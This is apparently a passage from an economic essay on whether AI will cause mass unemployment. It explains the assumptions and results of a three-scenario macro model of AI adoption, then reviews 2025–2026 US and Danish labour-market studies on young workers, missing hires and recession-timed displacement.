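| Gain on each (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share AI does alone (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The scenarios also differ in how quickly employers outside offices advertise the extra jobs they need to fill. These employers advertise fastest in the extreme case, which makes that case slightly less severe.

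Multiplying m by d gives the share of all tasks that people or firms do with AI. This share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by January 2030, depending on the scenario. It has to double roughly every 14 months to reach 12 percent, and every nine or ten months to reach 30 percent. Firms' use of AI hardly grew in the Census figures for early 2026, so even the substantial scenario would require adoption to speed up again.

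### From tasks to output

The gain in the economy's productivity is approximately

labour share × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The 0.6 is there because pay makes up 60 percent of national income, and AI lowers the cost only of tasks that workers used to do. The middle two numbers say that AI is used for 12 percent of those tasks, and the last is the saving on each. (The exact solution is 2.9 percent, since the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.)

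Neither ψ nor ρ appears in the formula. If the cost of doing the accounts falls to 64 percent of its old level, productivity rises by the same amount whether AI helps an accountant or does the work alone. ψ and ρ affect who receives the money and how many accountants there are.

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also respond by investing more. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent, and firms end up with 13.8 percent more machines, buildings and computers than they would have had without AI.

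### The three scenarios

The table gives the results for the start of 2030. "Above" and "below" are relative to the same economy without AI, which grows at 2 percent a year.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | | 1.6% above | 8.3% above | 32.4% above |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | | 0.4% above | 0.3% below | 11.5% below |
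| Pay in other occupations | | 1.1% above | 5.9% above | 33.6% above |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI's effect on unemployment is too small to notice in the figures. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster in the final year than at the height of the dot-com boom, but unemployment is only a few tenths of a percentage point above the 4.2 percent recorded in June 2026.

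Only the extreme scenario puts unemployment in Amodei's range, near the bottom. By the end of the simulation, there would be about 22 million fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026 and about 14 million more unemployed people than in normal times, so roughly 8 million would have moved to other work. Mass unemployment has to last for years, and the simulation ends too soon to show whether this would. But the share of tasks done with AI is still rising by about 13 percentage points a year when it ends, so unemployment would very probably keep rising for a while.

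The name "Extreme" is slightly misleading. In this scenario, which has 12 percent unemployment, AI is used for 30 percent of the economy's tasks, or 48 percent of cognitive work, and does nine tenths of that alone. It therefore automates a little under half of what office workers and professionals do today.

### Why growth and unemployment rise together

In the model, the economy can boom while one worker in eight is looking for a job. Unemployment usually rises when customers stop spending and firms cut production, so it rises as output falls. In the model it rises because firms no longer need certain people in order to produce. The same quantities that raise output, m and d, also determine how many office tasks disappear from people's jobs.

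Unemployment reduces output, but by much less than AI increases it. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with pay that adjusts at once, so that nearly every cognitive worker stays employed. GDP was then 36.6 percent above its path without AI, compared with 32.4 percent in the original run. Unemployment of 12 percent therefore reduces output by about 3 percent, a large loss by the standards of an ordinary recession.

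Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which means that when a task gets 10 percent cheaper, firms buy only about 5 percent more of it. That is far below 1, the value at which cheaper work would keep everyone in an occupation busy. So when AI makes accountants faster, half of the time it saves goes into extra accounting and the other half leaves the occupation. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and using a single value for all cognitive work rules out the case in which the number of software developers grows while payroll clerks disappear. The third premise of the case for mass unemployment, that automation shrinks the occupation, is an input to the model, so the model's results are not evidence for it.

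### Why pay rises outside offices

Pay in the other occupations rises because what they produce becomes scarce compared with everything else. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers start more projects, and each one needs builders, whom AI cannot replace.

In the model, the number of workers employers want in the other occupations rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent of extra output and falls by half a percent for each 1 percent of extra pay. In the extreme scenario, output rises by about a third, and so does pay in these occupations. As a result, employers want about 15 percent more workers in them than before. They would want many more if pay stayed flat. Pay rises this much because few office workers manage to move into these occupations and compete for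 the jobs.

The difficulty of changing occupations causes both the pay rise and the unemployment. If clerks could become electricians in a month, unemployment would be low and electricians' pay would rise much less.

### How slow pay cuts turn into job losses

AI lowers the pay at which every cognitive worker would have a job, which Korinek and colleagues call the clearing wage. They assume that actual pay closes half the gap to it each year, measured in logarithms. If the clearing wage for a $50,000 job suddenly drops to $30,000, employers pay about $38,700 after one year and about $34,100 after two. Until pay reaches the clearing wage, they employ only the people whose work is worth what they are paid. They first stop replacing people who leave, then dismiss any remaining surplus workers.

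Nobody knows how fast pay would really adjust, since it moves slowly for people who keep their jobs and quickly for new hires. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between, arguing that a large, visible and permanent shock weakens the usual resistance to pay cuts, as happened in 2009 and 2020. They then tested others, with these results for the extreme scenario:

| Share of the pay gap left after a year | None | 50% | 75% | 90% |
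|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

The technology is the same in all four columns. Even with the most rigid pay, unemployment does not come near 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range.

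The assumed rigidity of pay matters much less in the substantial scenario, where total unemployment is 4.6 percent at the central value and 5.2 percent when pay is most rigid.

### Who receives the gains

Korinek and colleagues also varied how readily investors supply more capital, meaning machines, buildings and computing power. In their central case, the stock of capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting it, and average pay in the extreme scenario rises 9.7 percent above its path without AI. If data centres and power stations are slower to build and the stock grows by only 1 percent, the owners of existing capital can charge a lot more, and average pay falls 9.2 percent below that path. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, average pay rises by 30 percent.

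Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, instead of about 60 percent of the smaller one (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). All the extra income goes to owners of capital, though in practice many workers own shares through pensions. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of 9 percent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everybody else more than 20 percent better off.

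They also describe a worse combination, in which AI spreads only as far as in the substantial scenario but replaces people as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and capital arrives slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain.

### What full automation would do in the model

None of the scenarios covers the case that the developers describe, in which AI does all or nearly all computer-based work. The paper's equation for where workers end up can be applied to it, though. The share of workers that the economy needs in the other occupations, once everyone has moved, is

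0.376 ÷ (1 − R), where R = m × d × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−a/2)]

Here 0.376 is the cognitive group's share today, and R is the share of today's work that no longer needs a person to do it. Automated tasks count fully towards R, tasks that AI only helps with count in part, and new tasks are subtracted. In the extreme scenario, R is 0.28 and the other occupations need 52 percent of workers, so about 15 percent of all workers have to leave the cognitive group.

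If AI does all cognitive work (m × d = 0.624) alone (ψ = 1) and no new tasks appear (ρ = 0), the bracket equals 1, R is 0.624, and the formula gives 0.376 ÷ 0.376 = 1. All workers are then needed in the other occupations, so the entire 62.4 percent in cognitive occupations, or about 100 million people, would have to move there. This is close to being true by definition, since occupations without tasks employ nobody, but the calculation shows how large the move would be. Every displaced worker would have to change groups to find a job, whereas in ordinary times only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job crosses between the two groups, in either direction.

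The developers' claim also covered less than all cognitive work, which includes nursing and other jobs that people cannot do remotely. If AI automated only the jobs that people can do entirely from home, 37 percent of the total, occupations outside the cognitive group would need 60 percent of workers. About 22 percent of all workers would have to leave the cognitive group, and another 15 percent would move within it, for example from claims handling to nursing.

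The paper's figures for job search give a rough estimate of unemployment. Even with unlimited vacancies, an unemployed office worker can find work outside the group at a rate of at most 0.76 × μ a month, where 0.76 is the highest monthly rate for somebody searching in their own field. This limit is 13 percent a month with the ordinary barrier and 3 percent with the barrier in the extreme scenario. The estimate assumes that AI displaces people evenly over the three and a half years to January 2030 and that nobody retires early or gives up looking.

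| What AI automates | Workers who must leave the cognitive group | Added unemployment, ordinary barrier | Added unemployment, extreme barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as in the extreme scenario | 15% | 3 points | 8 points |
| Every job that can be done from home | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| All cognitive work | 62% | 11 points | 34 points |

The estimate of 8 points is close to the 8.1 points that the extreme scenario adds in the full simulation. If every job that can be done from home were automated, total unemployment, including the normal 3.8 percent, would be about 8 percent with the ordinary barrier and 16 percent with the higher one. Ten percent lies between these rates, so the outcome depends as much on how easily people change occupation as on what AI can do. The higher barrier seems more realistic because so many people would be searching at once. These figures also leave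 out any wait for the 15 percent who move within the cognitive group.

Anthropic put an interactive version of the model online, and its most extreme settings give a similar result. According to Gizmodo, they produce an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. Layoffs at an insurer, for example, do not cause nearby restaurants to close. The model also has no recessions or financial crashes. Including these effects would raise unemployment, most of all in the extreme scenario, where cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their income. The model also omits the demand created by building data centres, which some of the reviewers pointed out would lower unemployment in the short run. Government help would lower it too, but Korinek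 and colleagues leave out any policy response.

The model also leaves out robots. In it, displaced office workers can move into occupations whose work AI cannot do, at rising pay. If robots began to do warehouse work, driving or building before 2030, fewer of those jobs would be available and unemployment would be higher. This is largely why the simulation stops at 2030. Trammell and Korinek argue in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* that, in the longer run, automating all production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall.

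The model has only two groups of workers, which can make unemployment look too low or too high. Everyone in a group earns the same and can switch between its occupations without delay, so a dismissed call-centre agent can become a lawyer as easily as find another call-centre job. This makes unemployment look too low. So does the assumption about pay for workers who move to the other group. In the extreme scenario, a clerk who finds a job on a building site immediately earns 50 percent more than the colleagues who kept their desk jobs, although people who lose a job and change occupation usually take a pay cut. The model could also overstate unemployment, because some cognitive occupations might grow as AI makes their work cheaper, and a model with one cognitive group cannot show them hiring dismissed bookkeepers. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some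 thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

The model also assumes a fixed labour force, so everyone who loses a job keeps looking until they find another. In reality many would retire, study or stop looking, so the model's unemployment rate is too high.

Finally, in Korinek and colleagues' model, AI speeds up research only slightly. By 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is just 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments and because new ideas get harder to find. The model accounts for faster progress in AI itself only through the numbers chosen for the scenario. If AI accelerates its own development, as some laboratories report it already does, its abilities in 2030 could exceed those in the extreme scenario.

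On balance, the omissions probably make the unemployment figure for the extreme scenario too low, since a fall in spending on that scale would be hard to avoid. They matter much less for the modest and substantial scenarios, where it is harder to say whether they make the figures too high or too low.

### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine business emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a person displaced by it would need to find a job in another occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into values for the model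 and ran it.

The typical respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, more than in the substantial scenario. But they expect people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do, and half of that use to help workers. They think finding a new occupation would take about eight months. With these answers, the model puts GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent, almost exactly as in the substantial scenario. The answers of the middle half of respondents give unemployment between 4 and 6 percent. According to Anthropic, about one in ten respondents holds views in line with the extreme scenario.

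The survey did not ask the public to forecast unemployment, and their answers are a bit inconsistent. People in cognitive occupations said that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours, but their answers about the eight tasks implied that it would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work. They may be overestimating AI's ability to do other people's jobs or underestimating its ability to do their own.

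### How economists' forecasts compare

The lowest well-known estimate is Daron Acemoglu's. He uses the same multiplication as above but with smaller inputs, because he thinks most of the tasks now exposed to AI either are worth little or cannot yet be reliably automated. He gets a productivity gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.4 percent over the six years from 2024 to 2030, compared with 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 3.1 percent in the substantial one. He made the calculation in 2024, before agents could finish tasks that take a person several days. His inputs now look low given what AI can do, but much less so given what firms use it for.

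*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with exceptional records, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. That is slightly above the modest scenario of the Anthropic model, whose three scenarios imply average growth of about 2.3, 3.6 and 7.6 percent over the same years. The economists' reasons included delays in adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

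The participants also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a probability of 14 percent. Even then, they expected growth of only 3.3 percent a year, and the AI specialists expected 3.7 percent, about the same as in Anthropic's substantial scenario. Economists put the upper end of the plausible range at 5.5 percent. In terms of the model, they assume a very high m and expect a low d. Karger and colleagues found that differing beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI explained more of the experts' disagreement than differing beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

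The economists were more pessimistic about jobs than those growth figures suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, reports that they expected unemployment of about 6 percent in the rapid case. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent by 2030, a drop of nearly 10 million people, though some of those would have left anyway as the population ages. If the 6 percent applies to 2030, about 55.6 percent of adults would be working. The figure is 55.2 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where unemployment is 12 percent and nobody leaves the labour force. The shortage of jobs is almost the same in both, but unemployment is lower in the economists' forecast because people who have stopped looking for work aren't counted as unemployed.

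The survey should be treated with some caution. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited ended up in the final sample, and the economists in it were younger and more often European than those invited. AI has also advanced quickly since the survey. In its "moderate" scenario for 2030, AI completes nearly all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. By November 2026 the best models could finish some software tasks of about that length, although not yet as reliably as a person.

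Korinek expects it to become clearer in the next year or two which scenario is unfolding. He told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that this period would show how fast AI's abilities, its use and the gains from it are growing. The scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026 and hardly differ before the end of 2027, so current employment data cannot yet be used to tell them apart. A recession with some other cause could make them hard to distinguish for longer.

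## What the labour market shows so far

US unemployment was a little over 4 percent in May 2025, when Amodei warned that it could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent. Most of the five years are still to come, so his warning could still prove right, but there is now enough data to look for early signs.

### Few layoffs and few hires

American employers are laying off very few people. In the last full week of November, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since May 1969 (Revell, 2026, *Jobless claims plunge to lowest level since 1969*). The economist Thomas Simons warned that Thanksgiving may have distorted that week's seasonal adjustment (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*). But the four-week average was also low, at 194,000, compared with a peak of 250,750 in June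 2023 (Brown, 2026, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*).

Employers are not hiring many people. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell, to 4 percent, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Over the past year the labour force has shrunk by 1 million. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of that, but some people may have given up looking for office work. If all 1 million had kept looking without success, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 percent.

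In October, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4 percent of their staff and laid off 1 percent, while 2.1 percent of workers quit. Low hiring and low quitting reinforce each other, with or without AI. Most new employees replace somebody who has left, so employers have fewer jobs to fill when fewer people quit. The drop in hiring then gives workers less reason to quit.

However, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that vacancies reached 4.6 percent of all posts in October, the highest rate since May 2024. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the fields where AI could replace the most work. But the hiring rate did not rise. Vacancies are also becoming a less reliable guide, because AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

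### Young workers in exposed occupations

Low overall unemployment could hide losses in a small group. The best-known evidence of such losses is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used data from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American employees. They followed the full-time staff of firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from Eloundou and her co-authors.

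ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

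Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors conclude that AI has not caused widespread job loss.

The gap comes from hiring, as firms have taken on fewer young workers in exposed occupations since 2022. Young workers already in those jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and base pay has hardly changed. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand tasks over to it. Where they mostly use it for help, young workers' employment shows no consistent decline, and older workers' employment has tended to rise.

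This fits Amodei's concern about entry-level jobs. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes weaknesses in the evidence. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

In a longer-running sample, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates also narrows this gap, to 9 points with a margin of error of about 10. The gap may narrow because graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying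 to measure.

Even at face value, the missing jobs amount to only about 1 percent of all jobs, because people aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, question whether AI caused the weakness. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which show the broad occupational group each claimant last worked in. Dividing the number of claimants in each group by the number of people employed in it gives an approximate risk of claiming benefits.

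The risk of unemployment is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming, than in barely exposed ones, such as construction. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But the risk in exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off in the quarters after it. If AI had caused the rise, the risk should have kept growing as more firms adopted AI.

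The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Frank and colleagues allowed for the possibility that higher rates hurt exposed occupations more, they found no significant additional effect after ChatGPT's release. Without that adjustment, the effect looked large.

The same study examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, but those gaps opened before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. After that, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found their first jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned more. Their higher earnings would be odd if AI had made these skills worthless.

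The benefit records are strong evidence that something other than AI caused the layoffs in exposed occupations. They are much weaker evidence about beginners, since people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Employers could stop hiring graduates with little effect on the records, so the claims are compatible with the gap in the ADP data. The LinkedIn results challenge the ADP data more directly because they concern the same young people, but they include no job that started after December 2024, and AI agents that can finish a day's work arrived later. In a few states, including California and Washington, benefit claims from computer occupations did rise after ChatGPT appeared, so AI may have contributed there.

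### The graduates of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They used data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at the summer of 2026, which they think may be the first in which firms used enough AI to affect graduates noticeably.

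Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates start looking for work then. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group.

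The official unemployment rate might miss graduates who want a job but have not started looking or have stopped. Fairlie and Wu added these people, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation's work can be done remotely. This matters because remote work is close to the computer-based work that the developers expect AI to take over. But the link may have other causes, since employers can also move remote jobs abroad and may prefer experienced people for jobs where beginners have no colleague beside them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that controlling for remote work made little difference to the gap in their data.

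The survey covers relatively few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment. A collapse in graduate employment would be easier to detect, and the survey shows no sign of one.

### Studies that find no effect

The most detailed data on who uses AI come from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. It compares workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots with workers whose employers did not. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and the margins of error exclude effects larger than 1 percent.

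Humlum and Vestergaard have since repeated the exercise. According to Frank and colleagues' summary, nearly everyone now uses chatbots in workplaces that support them, but there is still no measurable effect on earnings. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that young workers' employment has declined in Denmark too, but not mainly in workplaces that encourage AI. This weakens the case that employers' own use of AI caused the decline, though firms could also lose work to rivals who use it.

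If AI were replacing office workers in large numbers, the share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI should fall. The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for this change in the United States, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed remarkably steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab has since compared employment in more and less exposed occupations, and Meng and Chen list this work among the studies that found no clear relative decline in the more exposed ones.

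Peter McCrory's July 2026 review for Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from unemployment data. The unemployment rate of people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude's users automate had not risen relative to that of people in less exposed jobs. There were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and the employment rate of people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades. However, McCrory found that hiring of young people in highly exposed occupations had weakened over the past year, as Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding little harm, but other researchers have found much the same pattern.

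A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. Meng and Chen tested whether such studies could. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours. This is more than the roughly 2 percent of cognitive work calculated from Claude's records, probably because workers count all the time they spend with an AI tool. They reported that AI saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the United States would have lost only about 2 to 4 million jobs, spread over many occupations and several years.

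Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison. If employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time AI saves, about 3.6 hours of work would be lost for every ten hours that people do with AI. The employment data rule out only losses above about 3.9 hours, so they are consistent with employers having made cuts in that proportion and with no job losses. The exact limits are uncertain because the calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way.

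### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. An insurer that stops hiring trainee clerks immediately employs fewer young people, but it does not add to benefit claims, cut the pay of its existing staff or noticeably change the national mix of occupations. Young workers' employment can therefore fall while the other figures barely change.

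The starting date for measuring job losses matters because the pandemic distorted hiring. Many office employers expanded quickly in 2021 and 2022, so ChatGPT appeared near the top of a hiring boom. An occupation with 100 workers in 2019, 120 in late 2022 and 108 in 2026 would have lost 10 percent of its workers since ChatGPT appeared but gained 8 percent since before the pandemic. Someone who counts only from November 2022 could mistake a correction after the boom for displacement by AI.

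Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers. If so, the decline since then has taken them below that position. The reply is partly persuasive, but they acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT.

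The studies also disagree about the effect of interest rates. Frank and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing in benefit claims to interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect employment in general, but find them a poor explanation for the especially large fall in entry-level hiring in exposed jobs. In their August paper, the 18-point difference is almost unchanged after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Meng and Chen cite Tucker (2026), who used official records to find a 12.4 percent decline in employment among people aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

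Higher interest rates probably explain much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023. They explain the later period less well, because the gap among young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Finally, the studies use exposure scores in different ways. Frank and colleagues had to average the scores over 22 broad groups because the benefit records contain nothing finer, whereas the ADP data distinguish several hundred occupations. An average for office and administrative support combines payroll clerks with receptionists, whose work AI affects differently. The scores also don't show whether people use AI to help with a task or to replace the person doing it. If these two uses push employment in opposite directions, a study that mixes them could find no effect even when both effects are real.

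Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the use of AI to automate tasks was one standard deviation higher. Use that mainly helped workers was not associated with a significant decline. This is the best evidence so far that AI is responsible for part of the gap, because interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would not be expected to affect occupations differently depending on how AI is used in them. It is still a correlation, and evidence that exposed firms cut young workers only after adopting AI, while similar firms without it kept hiring, would be much stronger. Even then, firms choose when to adopt AI, often for reasons that also affect hiring.

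### People whom nobody hired

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and normally replaces the 15 who leave each year. If AI leads it to hire only ten a year, it will have 75 clerks after five years, and no clerk will have claimed unemployment benefit because of AI. Some of the 25 people it would otherwise have hired may be unemployed, but others will have taken different jobs or stayed at university, so the unemployment rate will reflect only part of the loss.

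A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, tries to count the people missing from white-collar work. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the report's definition, which is much narrower than the cognitive occupations. If employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, there would be about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that these workers are "not being hired in the first place".

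The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019 than before, the gap would be 1.5 million. Slower growth in the working-age population could explain some of that slowdown. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

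Without relying on a trend line, the report also finds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Office employment rarely shrinks for three years while the economy grows. The report also finds that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged.

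British employers may be doing something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

If all 1.5 million missing workers were unemployed and looking for work, the US unemployment rate would be almost a percentage point higher, at a little under 5 percent. That would not be mass unemployment. The missing hires matter because they could be the start of the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which employers stop filling posts before they start dismissing people.

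### Few people displaced, or a delay until the next recession

One interpretation is that AI displaces few people. Employers have had capable chatbots for four years, and layoffs are near their historic low. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports Arvind Narayanan's argument that as AI does more of the core task, people spend more of their time checking and supervising. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as wanting someone to share the blame or not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. He also notes that world growth averaged 2.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2 percent of the 2010s, which does not look like the start of an economic revolution.

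The other reading is that employers will displace people in the next recession. Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei suggested in October 2025 that the full effects of AI might not be visible until then. A year later their colleague Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition, and that automation eliminates few jobs in a healthy economy but more in a slowdown. In its November 2026 outlook, Goldman expects about one more year of low hiring and low layoffs before AI displacement begins to have a larger effect. It does not forecast a recession in 2027.

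Goldman's evidence for this pattern comes from routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Their share of American employment dropped in steps rather than declining smoothly as computers and machines improved. The drops came in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the share did not recover afterwards.

There are good reasons for automation to cut jobs in steps, during recessions, rather than steadily. Dismissing people is unpleasant, costs money and damages morale, and a profitable firm can put it off. A firm that is losing money has to cut staff, and it will start with the work that software can do. When sales recover, it buys more software instead of rehiring. A recession also closes the firms that automated least, and the firms that replace them don't hire for the old jobs.

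The effect on unemployment depends mostly on timing. Nine percent of workers is about 15 million people. If AI displaced them evenly over ten years and each found work within six months, about 750,000 would be unemployed at any one time, adding less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If employers instead displaced half of them during a two-year recession and each took a year to find work, about 3.7 million more people would be unemployed, adding 2.2 points. The recession that began in December 2007 raised unemployment by about 5 points. An equally severe one starting from 4 percent, with the 2.2 points added, would take the rate to about 11 percent. Goldman's estimate is therefore compatible with unemployment above 10 percent for a while, though still far below the 20 percent at the top of Amodei's range.

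The analogy with routine jobs has limits, because some occupations shrink without a downturn. The number of bank tellers has fallen since 2010, a period with only one short recession, because banks could leave positions unfilled when people left. Employers could reduce office staff in the same way.

Both readings predict low layoffs in an expansion, so we cannot tell from the present figures which is right. The claim that displacement will come only with a recession is also hard to refute before one arrives. If employers then rehired their claims clerks and junior programmers when sales recovered, that claim would be much weaker. A long expansion in which AI kept improving, firms used it for far more of their work and layoffs stayed low would also weaken it, though more slowly.

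### What partial automation can reveal about complete automation

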